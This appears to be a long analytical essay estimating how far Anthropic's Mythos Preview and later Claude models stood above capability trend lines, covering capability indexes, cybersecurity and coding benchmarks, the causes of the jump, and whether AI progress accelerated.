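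The shortage of hard benchmarks is a bigger problem, because tests that are easy for Mythos Preview barely constrain its score. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis on the blog Point Estimate, measured the error bars on Anthropic's chart and converted them into a range about five months wide. That range would run from roughly 2.5 to 7.5 months if centred on a lead of 5.1 months.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because any two of the random 80% samples behind Anthropic's error bars share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, samples like these give error bars only about half as wide as the usual sampling error. If the same holds for the AECI, the interval would run from about zero to ten months.

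### The same model on the public index

Epoch AI's public table has no score for Mythos Preview, so *How good is Mythos?* reconstructed one. Running Epoch's published code on the benchmarks Anthropic had reported gave 160.35, about one month ahead of the industry trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed coding benchmark and adding a few others raised the score to 161.5 and the lead to two months. Converting the AECI score directly to the public scale gave 161.

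A commenter on Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) used a simpler conversion. Three earlier Claude models scored about 2.5 points higher on Epoch's index than on Anthropic's, and adding the same amount to Mythos Preview's score gives 163 or 164. That would put the model three to four months ahead of the industry. But this estimate relies on the difference between the indexes staying the same at higher scores, and we have no model at that level to check it against.

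Estimates of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend differ, at one or two months versus Anthropic's five, mostly because they compare it with different groups of models. Eight Claude models set company records on Epoch's public index between June 2024 and February 2026. A line fitted to those eight rises 14.3 points a year and reaches 155.6 on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch's industry line was at about 159.5 that day. A score between 160.35 and 161.5 is therefore one or two points above the industry line but 4.7 to 5.9 points above the Claude line. The lead over the Claude line equals four to five months of progress, very close to Anthropic's result.

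*Over eight months of progress in two* also suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the AECI. If that were the main cause of the jump, the jump should mostly disappear when the internal benchmarks are left out, but it doesn't. However, the public benchmarks are not fully independent evidence, because Anthropic ran many of those tests itself.

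The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar comparison soon after the announcement and found no acceleration across the industry. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports this finding, along with Greenblatt's doubts about whether the analysis is meaningful. Mowshowitz prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. He argues that those models did worse on the ECI than their general ability would suggest, and that Mythos Preview probably has the same relative weaknesses.

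Comparing Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models is better for judging whether a new training run produced an unusual gain, because Claude models usually have roughly the same mix of skills. The industry trend line is better for judging whether the most capable AI in the world arrived early, and by that standard Mythos Preview was only slightly early.

The date adds about another month of uncertainty. Epoch's line uses the dates when models became generally available, but Mythos Preview's date is that of a restricted release. Four weeks later, it was still not generally available. Counting from then would remove the one-month lead and halve the two-month lead. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version, would make the lead longer.

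### Cybersecurity

Mythos Preview's largest well-supported lead is in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index, the Cyber-ECI. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was two to three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

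*How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different conclusion the month before. It pooled the cybersecurity tests then available and estimated leads of 0.75 months for Mythos Preview and 1.36 months for GPT-5.5. The upper end of its range for Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months.

The estimates differ partly because testers used two versions of the model. Some of the first results came from an early checkpoint, which Epoch found was very close to GPT-5.5. Project Glasswing's partners received a much stronger version in April. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks, and in the results that *How good is Mythos?* used, no model completed the harder network, Cooling Tower. AISI later found that the April version completed it in three of ten attempts. The smaller estimate therefore seems to rest at least partly on results from the weaker version.

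The two analyses also disagree about CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past software flaws. The model reads a description of each flaw and must write code that uses it to crash the program. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* considers CyberGym unsaturated and uses it as its strongest evidence against a large jump.

Epoch considers CyberGym essentially saturated. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and the instructions don't make clear that crashing the program in some other way earns no credit. When any crash counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. Much of the gap between 83% and 100% may therefore have little to do with skill. If so, similar scores can't show that the two models are equally good.

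Two harder tests appeared later. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in several kinds of program. Big improvements on these two tests, on AISI's networks and on a set of financial contracts account for much of the Cyber-ECI jump. Epoch's larger estimate is more convincing because it uses the version that partners received and includes tests hard enough to separate the models. The estimate is still very uncertain, with an interval of 3 to 13 months.

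Mythos Preview's improvement looks sudden partly because of how people count success. Taking over The Last Ones, AISI's easier network, takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 28 in its best attempt, four steps short of a full takeover. Full takeovers rose from none to three in ten attempts, but the improvement in steps completed was more modest. Mowshowitz quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that a poorly chosen benchmark can make any continuous progress look discontinuous. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks that crossing the threshold is sometimes what matters.

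The Cyber-ECI mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed. The monthly total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. It reached about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

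These counts depend on effort as well as ability. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, so partners searched much more than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. The seven-month lead therefore applies to writing exploits and may not extend to the rest of cybersecurity.

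### Coding, knowledge and research

Mythos Preview's biggest lead on any single benchmark was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It scored 93.9%, which *How good is Mythos?* puts ten months ahead of the trend. This lead is also one of the least reliable, because record scores had hardly risen for almost a year and even a small improvement would have equalled many months of progress.

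The benchmark is also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems and found serious faults in 82, such as tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones. Memorised answers would explain this, though Anthropic says memorisation was not the main reason for the model's improvement.

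SWE-bench Pro is a newer test with different problems, and Mythos Preview was about three months ahead on it. Its designers chose code that was less likely to be in training data, but Anthropic's detector gave the model's solutions a median memorisation probability of 42%, against 35% on SWE-bench Verified. Either more of the test was in Mythos Preview's training data than expected or the detector is unreliable. Leaving SWE-bench Pro out would lower the 161.5 estimate by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress.

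Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without web search, up from the previous record of 46.4%. Scores had been rising so quickly that this was only 1.2 months ahead of trend. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the model was on trend. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information online, it scored 86.9%, and GPT-5.5 Pro later scored 90.1%.

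Anthropic's tests of AI research skills also gave uneven results. In one, a model has to speed up a program that trains a language model. The average speed-up was 16.5-fold for Opus 4.5, 34-fold for Opus 4.6 and 52-fold for Mythos Preview, so the second improvement was proportionally smaller than the first. On a task that involved training a four-legged robot, the same models scored 19.5, 21.0 and 30.9, and nearly all the improvement came with Mythos Preview. Whether an analyst finds a jump could therefore depend on which test they use.

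METR's time horizon doesn't show how far above trend Mythos Preview was. It was the first model to score above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and if the horizon doubles every four months, a model exactly on trend would have reached 17 hours by 7 April. A result above 16 hours is therefore consistent with anything from no lead to a very large one.

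*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon by fitting earlier models' time horizons to their AECI scores. It predicted 40.3 hours at a 50% success rate and 5.5 hours at 80%. METR could not confirm the 40.3-hour figure because its longest task takes 30 hours. Greenblatt, who also worked from Anthropic's chart, expected about 3.5 hours at 80%. Both predictions assume that the AECI jump is real, so neither is independent evidence of it.

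### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic investigated the jump because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and a sharp rise in the trend could be a sign that a model has crossed it. The company concluded that this had not happened. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and attributed those gains to human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. It withheld the details because it considered the research commercially and scientifically sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more information.

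That explanation is in Anthropic's interest, and the public cannot check the most important evidence for it. The company's other arguments are easier to assess. One is that Mythos Preview could not have helped much with the research that produced it, so any speed-up from the model would show up in later models. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, and that in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a human had specified.

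Another argument relies on a staff survey, in which employees reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold from Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. In its view, doubling the rate would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Greenblatt questions the figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, partly because it is unclear what the company means by productivity. He would expect advanced AI much sooner if he believed the figure.

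His own estimates are much lower, but they support Anthropic's conclusion about the cause. Just before the announcement, he thought AI tools made engineering at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Six months of work at 1.2 times the normal speed would add only about five weeks of progress. AI assistance could therefore account for part of a five-month lead, but probably not most of it.

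The "human research" behind the advance could have produced a better training algorithm, better data, a new kind of post-training or a way to make a much larger model work. Anthropic's account is therefore compatible with a larger pre-training run.

### The case for a larger pre-training run

Anthropic has not disclosed Mythos Preview's size or training compute, but a leak described it as part of a new tier called Capybara, larger and more capable than the Opus models. The price fits that description. Mowshowitz notes that Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much as Opus 4.6's. On BrowseComp, Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 with about a fifth as many tokens, so the total cost was about the same. As with GPT-6 Astra, the lower token use fits a stronger base model, though post-training can also make a model more concise.

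Greenblatt expected a jump of this kind before Anthropic announced the model. He believed that scaled-up or improved pre-training was behind much of the progress in both Mythos and OpenAI's Spud. After the announcement, he estimated that Mythos Preview represented about eight months of progress over Opus 4.6, six of them visible in benchmarks. He had not written down a number beforehand, but says he would have guessed six or seven months.

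Mowshowitz similarly argues that a larger model should be above a trend made up of smaller ones, and that Anthropic's achievement was finding a way to train a model of that size usefully. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he cites as evidence that Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was almost exactly on the old trend line.

The shape of the rise also fits a larger training run better than it fits AI-assisted research. If AI tools were driving the gains, each model would help to build the next, and scores would probably curve upwards over several releases. A new base model arrives all at once, which fits the long straight section followed by one high point on Anthropic's chart. The shape is weaker evidence against other human advances, because a new post-training method could also arrive in a single release. Writing code faster also doesn't bring the necessary data centres online sooner,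 although better code can make up for some missing chips by making training more efficient.

### How large was the run?

Greenblatt later halved his guess of 10²⁷ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁶. He assumed that Anthropic used a third of the roughly 500,000 chips in an Amazon data-centre cluster for three months, at about 30% of their maximum speed. A commenter assumed about 300,000 of the same chips running at 40% of their maximum speed for the same period, and got 1.3 × 10²⁷. Neither had any information about the actual run. Most of the difference between their estimates comes from how many chips each assumed Anthropic could spare.

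Mythos Preview was not an unusually large training run for the industry under either estimate. The original guess of 10²⁷ FLOP was about on the long-run trend, and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be about five months behind it. Scale alone would therefore be a poor explanation for a large lead over all other AI models, but Mythos Preview was only a month or two ahead on the industry's general index.

Anthropic's own five-month lead would require a larger increase in compute. By the earlier formula, the size of the increase depends on how old the previous base model was. If Anthropic had last pre-trained one for Opus 4 in May 2025, the new run would have needed 10 to 19 times as much compute, depending on how fast effective compute was growing. If it had pre-trained another for Opus 4.5 in November, the new run would have needed only five to nine times as much. Across both cases, Greenblatt's lower estimate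 would imply that the previous run used about 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Guesses about the model's size are consistent with a step of that kind. Commenters on Greenblatt's post suggested around 10 trillion parameters for Mythos Preview and 3 to 5 trillion for Opus, based on remarks by Elon Musk and the memory of the hardware each model might run on. If Anthropic increased the training text in proportion to the parameters, compute would grow with the square of the size, so a model 2 to 3.3 times as large would take roughly 4 to 11 times the compute. Commenters also disagreed sharply about how well hardware predicts model size, so these guesses show only that the explanation is possible.

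### The case for post-training

The rival explanation is that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview much more reinforcement learning on cybersecurity. Hacking suits this kind of training because there is plenty of open-source software to practise on, and a program can check whether an attack worked far more easily than it can invent one. Anthropic already had similar training environments for coding agents, and its safety teams had years of experience testing models' hacking skills. On this view, the larger base model made Mythos Preview modestly better at many tasks, and the targeted training produced the much larger gain in hacking.

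Anthropic says only that the model went through "substantial post-training", without describing the tasks, so this too is an inference. The main evidence for it is that Mythos Preview's biggest leads are in work that a computer can check. The model was about seven months ahead of the industry at writing exploits, about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro and one month ahead on Humanity's Last Exam.

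Greenblatt expected gains from better pre-training to feel especially large in areas where reinforcement learning helps less. The benchmarks don't show this, but they are a poor test of his prediction because most of them measure work with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps more. Tests of factual knowledge should be more informative, but their results are mixed. Mowshowitz reports a huge jump on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, but Mythos Preview did not set a record on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions.

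The two causes can also strengthen each other. Greenblatt expected better pre-training to multiply the gains from reinforcement learning, so the same cybersecurity training might have achieved less on a smaller base model. Long attacks benefit especially from such improvements because one mistake can ruin the whole attempt.

Even so, a larger base model alone is unlikely to explain the cybersecurity result. GPT-5.5 also had a new base model, and its Pro version was six weeks ahead of the industry on the general index, about the same as the reconstructed lead for Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead in cybersecurity. If the central estimates are right, something beyond general capability put Mythos Preview another four or five months ahead in cybersecurity, and the most likely explanation is targeted post-training. A larger pre-training run is a more plausible explanation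 for the five-month gap between Mythos Preview and earlier Claude models, because that gap remains on public benchmarks that cover many other skills.

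## One-time shift or faster progress: the tests and the later models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its high score could have been an outlier, a one-time rise or the start of faster progress. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not know whether the trend would continue with future models. It has since scored several more Claude models on the same index, and by September it had concluded that the trend line moved up once and then kept its old slope. The later scores are strong evidence against a dramatic acceleration, but the error bars are too wide to rule out a modest one.

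### The slope ratio and its breakpoints

Anthropic's test for acceleration uses only the Claude models that set a company record on the AECI. The slope ratio compares their rate of progress after a breakpoint with the rate before it. Anthropic tried each of the three record-setting models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope is 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times the earlier slope. *Over eight months of progress in two* also lists the slopes for a break one model earlier, at Opus 4.5 (November 2025). With that break, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, an increase of only 1.86 times.

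A hypothetical example shows why the ratio is so much lower. Suppose a company sets a record every two months and gains one point a month, until its latest model scores five points above the trend line. If the later segment starts on the old line, the ratio depends on how many models come after the breakpoint.

| Models after the breakpoint | Later slope (points a month) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
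| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With only one model after the break, that model's score decides the whole slope. Every ordinary model in the later segment dilutes it.

If the rate of progress had instead doubled six models ago, the ratio would be 2 at that breakpoint and somewhat lower at later ones, because the earlier segment would include some of the faster progress. Anthropic's ratio rose sharply when the break moved later, which suggests that a single high score was responsible. The pattern isn't entirely consistent, since the third breakpoint, one record before Opus 4.5, gave a ratio of at least 1.86. A lasting acceleration that began with Mythos Preview would also have looked the same in April.

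The later breakpoint also magnifies measurement error. Suppose Mythos Preview's true score was up to three points higher or lower than Anthropic's estimate, about half the width of its 95% interval. The ratio could then be anywhere from 3.1 to 5.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, compared with about 1.4 to 2.3 with the break at Opus 4.5.

Anthropic reports that the ratio stays relatively stable when families of benchmarks or groups of models are dropped, but also that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method. The evidence for a bend is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

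Its other check refits the index as of each past release date. This matters because a new model often has results on hard tests that few other models have taken, so its first score may be too high and drop later. But no check on past data could show how the next model would score.

### What each explanation predicted

The explanations differ on how far above the old line later models should be. That line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. The table gives the predictions for two later models, using Anthropic's two fitted slopes for the cases where progress sped up.

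| Explanation | Predicted gap for Mythos 5 (9 June) | Predicted gap for Mythos 5.1 (1 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | About 0 | About 0 |
| Level shift | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Progress at 28.8 points a year | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| Progress at 67.4 points a year | 15.1 | 27.5 |

*Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump into an 87-hour time horizon for Mythos Preview and assumed that horizons would double every month from then on. At that rate, models would be completing tasks that take a person more than five years by the end of 2026. The post called this possible but said the jump was more likely an outlier. METR's November figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours. METR used a newer and harder set of tasks, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but public models have shown nothing like monthly doubling.

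### Where the later models landed

Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the old line, within the usual scatter. In May, Anthropic compared three models on the same 11 evaluations. Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, the new Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. The two Opus models were 1.4 points apart, which is a little over five weeks of progress at the old rate, so Opus 4.8 was also close to the line.

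Neither model changed the slope ratio, because neither beat Mythos Preview's record. The test therefore cannot detect a return to the old trend, which is a serious weakness.

Mythos 5 set a record when Anthropic scored it at 161.3, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic released it to selected partners in June, and released the same model to the public with more safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 followed in July with 162.1, which Anthropic considered statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's score. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 in September.

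Those last three scores come from different fits, because Anthropic refits the index for new system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Comparing them directly makes it look as if progress had almost stopped. In the September fit, Mythos 5 scored 159.5, down 1.8 points from June, and Opus 5 scored 160.7, down 1.4 points from July. Within that fit, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5, a gain made in 12 weeks. Subtracting Mythos 5's June score from Mythos 5.1's September score would give a gain of only 0.7 points.

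Comparing models only within a single card gives these rates:

| System card | Earlier model | Later model | Gain (points) | Days apart | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | 2.4 | 63 | 13.8 |
| September | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | 1.3 | 45 | 10.3 |
| September | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | 1.3 | 39 | 11.7 |
| September | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | 2.5 | 84 | 11.0 |

The June rate is almost exactly the old 13.6, and the September rates are slightly below it. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line. Adding the later gains and subtracting what the old trend would have added puts Mythos 5 at 5.8 points above the line, Opus 5 at 5.4 and Mythos 5.1 at 5.2. A level shift predicts these gaps far better than the other explanations.

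Anthropic drew the same conclusion. In June it argued that if the gains at Mythos Preview had started to compound, with each model helping to build a better successor, Mythos 5 should have been further above the trend line than Mythos Preview was. In September it called the jump a "one-time event" that had raised the whole trend line but had not permanently sped up later progress.

The June argument came early, because Anthropic's staff had used a version of Mythos Preview for only 15 weeks when Mythos 5 came out. Much of the work on Mythos 5 may already have been finished. Staff had used Mythos Preview for 27 weeks when Mythos 5.1 came out, so the September result is better evidence against compounding. Even so, research that began with Mythos Preview's help could take longer than 27 weeks to reach a finished model.

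The shift is also specific to Anthropic's own chart. On the public ECI, Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June, almost exactly on the industry trend line for reasoning models.

### What the error bars allow

These rates are uncertain because the scores behind them are imprecise. Anthropic's 95% interval is 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5 in the June card, and 158.2 to 169.0 for Mythos 5.1 in September. The intervals overlap, and the models' scores are only a few points apart.

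If the errors in the two June scores were independent, the change from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 7.6, or between −17 and +44 points a year. A rate of 28.8 points a year would be well within that range, while 67.4 would be above it.

The errors are probably not independent, because a random subset of the benchmarks that raises one Claude model's score will usually raise the next one's too. Much of the error then cancels when we subtract one score from the other. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the range would narrow to between about 0 and 28 points a year. Anthropic has not published the correlation, so 0.8 is only an illustration. As with Mythos Preview, the intervals themselves may also be too narrow.

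A longer comparison helps a little. The gains from the June and September cards add up to 4.9 points from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, or about 12 points a year. If the errors are independent, as assumed earlier, the true rise could be as large as 11.2 points. Progress at 28.8 points a year would have produced a rise of 11.6 points, just outside that range, while progress at one and a half times the old rate would have produced 8.2, well inside it. This calculation also leaves out some error from combining two separate fits.

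The outlier explanation is easier to reject. The lower ends of the intervals for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are all 1.4 to 2 points above the old line. The three results are not fully independent, since the models were tested on many of the same benchmarks and may share a base model, but one lucky score can't explain all three. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026, two months after it announced Mythos Preview, so it must at least have trained the newer model on later text.

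Refitting could also change the September result. Between the two cards, Anthropic's data grew from 67 benchmarks to 97 for Mythos 5 and from 40 to 64 for Opus 5, and both scores fell. Mythos 5.1's score is based on 46 benchmarks. If new models tend to lose points as more results are added, part of Mythos 5.1's lead over Mythos 5 may disappear, and the recent rate would look even slower. But the scores may have fallen because the whole scale changed, in which case the lead would remain.

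### A jump that did bring faster progress

Reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and faster progress, and Epoch AI found that they improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Two separate trend lines have more parameters than one, so they always fit past data at least as well. Epoch therefore went beyond comparing slopes and tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the early records, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more record and repeated the process.

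Epoch also tested how much its ranking of the curves depended on any single result. It removed one model at a time and did not rule out any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Because several steepening curves did nearly as well as the winning pair of lines, Epoch is confident that progress sped up but not about the exact growth rate.

Epoch sorted models into the two lines by type, whereas Anthropic's test sorts them by date. The difference matters when old and new kinds of model come out at the same time, as the Opus and Mythos models did in the spring of 2026. Each Claude family could have its own line, but the Mythos family had only three points by September, and Epoch wanted at least four or five before relying on a curve for predictions.

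Even Epoch's categories do not isolate a single cause. Around the time that models began to write out their reasoning, developers made more use of reinforcement learning and used more computation on each answer. Any of these changes could have raised the slope. Unlike the size of a base model, all three could be scaled up many times from a small starting point. A bigger pre-training run delivers most of its benefit at once, and the next one may be a year or more away. This may be why reasoning models changed the slope while Mythos Preview apparently changed only the level.

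The reasoning models also show the risk of judging too soon. The gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning lines started at 4.7 points and would have been about 8 after five months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1. An analyst would then have had to detect a 3.3-point increase in the gap using scores that are typically uncertain by about three points in either direction. The Claude gap shrank slightly between the two Mythos models, which is mildly reassuring, but the same test might have missed the reasoning models' acceleration, one of the clearest on record.

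### Whether Opus 5 gained from the larger models

Until July, the larger size of the Mythos models could explain the results without a shift of the whole trend line. Mythos models were five or six points above the line, and Opus models were on it. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score clearly above the line. Opus 4.8 was 2.8 points below Mythos Preview in May, and Opus 5 was 3.2 points above Mythos Preview in July, a gain of about 6 points. The old trend would have added only 2 or 3 points in that time.

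One explanation is that Anthropic used a Mythos model to help train Opus 5, as SemiAnalysis claimed it had used Claude 3.5 Opus to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic says it trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data from other models. This is little evidence for the explanation, because Anthropic says the same about Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and it doesn't identify the models that produced the data in any of the three models' cards.

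The timing at least suggests that Mythos Preview could have produced training data for later models. Anthropic's staff first used it seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out and five months before Opus 5, which left little time to produce and use the data for Opus 4.7 but ample time for Opus 5. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* worried that Opus 4.7 might already have depended on Mythos Preview just to stay on trend, and that Opus 5 might then run short of good training data and stop improving. Opus 5's gain makes that less likely.

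Opus 5's uneven results give some indirect support to the idea that it is a smaller model that learned a great deal from a larger one. The table compares four Claude models on Anthropic's research tasks. Higher scores are better on every task except forecasting, where the score measures error.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level chip code | 372× | 399× | 431× | 449× |
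| Speeding up language-model training | 51× | 61× | 70× | 69× |
| Training a four-legged robot | 24.7 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 31.3 |
| Writing a compiler (tests passed) | 70% | 77% | 85% | 81% |
| Time-series forecasting (error) | 4.78 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.68 |

Opus 5 beat or nearly matched Mythos 5 on the tasks where a model can keep measuring and improving its own result. It did worse than Mythos 5 on the compiler task, and on forecasting it did worse than even Opus 4.7.

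The difference was larger on a less structured task. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice and got stuck checking its own work both times. In one attempt, it dropped part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced no designs and gave no output for the last eight hours. One run of Mythos 5 and two of an unfinished Opus 5 are only anecdotal evidence, but they fit the idea that the index overstates how close the two models are.

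Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on hacking tasks, and the model was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. If Anthropic used a Mythos model to train Opus 5, that training evidently did not transfer all of the Mythos model's abilities.

Simpler explanations for Opus 5's rise are that Anthropic gave it a new base model or applied training methods first developed for Mythos. Either would lift a smaller model without data from a larger one. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and noted that its internal usage figures did not jump when Opus 5 arrived. Whatever the cause, the rise of the Opus family makes it more plausible that the whole Claude line has moved up. A forecaster who had treated Mythos models as a separate, larger class would have underestimated Opus 5.

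### METR's assessments and the unreleased models

METR has examined several of these models for Anthropic. In June, Anthropic reported that METR's testing agreed with its own conclusion that Mythos 5 was on the expected trend and well below the level of Anthropic's human engineers. METR's statement on Mythos 5.1 in September was more mixed. METR had 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ten working days of access to the model.

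Mythos 5.1's best result was on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible with limited resources. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, which METR considered consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills that matter for AI research. But METR also thought Anthropic might have trained its models on very similar tasks. On open-ended research and on judging conceptual arguments, Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level. METR suspected the model could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but expected it to speed up researchers noticeably. The overall score can therefore stay steady while the skills most likely to cause a later acceleration improve quickly.

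The public scores also leave out Anthropic's strongest models. In its August risk report, Anthropic described two models it had no plans to release and mentioned early signs of possible acceleration. It warned in September that its internal measures lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent change.

METR's November estimate, that progress at Anthropic had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, did draw on unreleased models. A one-time shift could account for some of that speedup, because a jump in level during the measured period also steepens the fitted line. Mythos Preview arrived about halfway through that year. A 5.8-point step at the midpoint adds between 5.8 and 8.7 points to the year's slope, depending on the fitting method. With a base slope of 13.6 points a year, progress would appear 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast even if the underlying rate had not changed.

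The step alone could therefore account for the bottom of METR's range, 1.5, but not for its central estimate of 1.9. Reaching 1.9 would have required progress apart from the step to be about a quarter to a half faster than before. The public scores up to September show no such speedup, though their error bars are wide enough to allow for one. The extra speed may have come from models that Anthropic has kept internal.

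Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic has not taken METR's finding seriously enough. He disputes the company's November judgment that Mythos 5.2 did not meet its threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research. He explains that METR's figure is for an internal system called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. He considers Models 3 and 4 close enough in ability for METR's figure to matter.

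The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anthropic's threshold requires AI assistance to have at least doubled progress, and METR's interval extends from below two to above two. A one-time gain from a larger base model would raise METR's measured rate without meeting Anthropic's threshold. If each new model is speeding up research on the next, the gap above the old trend line should start to widen as Anthropic's internal models, or their successors, are added to the public chart.

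## Whether to extend the line or forecast the next run

A forecaster can predict how good the best AI model will be in a year by extending the trend line, or by working out which large training runs will finish by then and estimating their effect. The two methods disagree most when a much larger run is due to finish within the year. The forecaster then has to decide whether to predict a score above the line.

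### The argument that the line already includes the big runs

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for the line in 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out. His subject was reinforcement learning. Some people thought that AI companies had been using poor practice tasks for it, and that better ones would bring a burst of progress. He disagreed, for four reasons:

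1. Past progress came from many separate advances. Some were large, and to insiders many of them looked like a reason to expect a jump.
2. Without those advances, progress would have slowed. A steady trend already depends on new ones continuing to arrive.
3. Companies had been improving their practice tasks since late 2024, so recent scores already included some of the benefit.
4. Extra effort on practice tasks would come at the expense of other work that was nearly as useful.

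Better tasks would therefore probably just keep the trend going. Greenblatt also doubted that companies could gain much by making fewer mistakes in their largest runs. He found it hard to imagine this increasing effective compute more than fourfold, and he equated a fourfold increase with about half a year of progress. That fits his estimate from a few months earlier that effective compute grows 16-fold a year.

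He does count perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend, or roughly one a decade. They are deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and large-scale pre-training on text, starting with OpenAI's GPT-1.

Part of the argument also applies to pre-training. METR's trend since GPT-2 spans several huge increases in pre-training compute, so anyone who extends it is assuming more of them. A big pre-training run also uses chips that could have gone to reinforcement learning, and some of its benefit replaces gains the company would have made anyway.

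The point about recent scores applies less well to pre-training. OpenAI's pre-training loss barely moved between GPT-4 and late 2025, so a trend line through its models from those years includes little benefit from better pre-training. A line that starts earlier includes more of that benefit, but its slope is out of date. Pre-training gains also come in larger steps. A company can add practice tasks every week, but it has to finish a new base model before it can release the gains from pre-training, and even a line with the right slope can't show when the next base model will arrive.

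Forecasts for 2025 give some support for extending the line. The one clear miss in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. A likely reason is that some forecasters expected the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) adds that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4 had produced no very large jumps.

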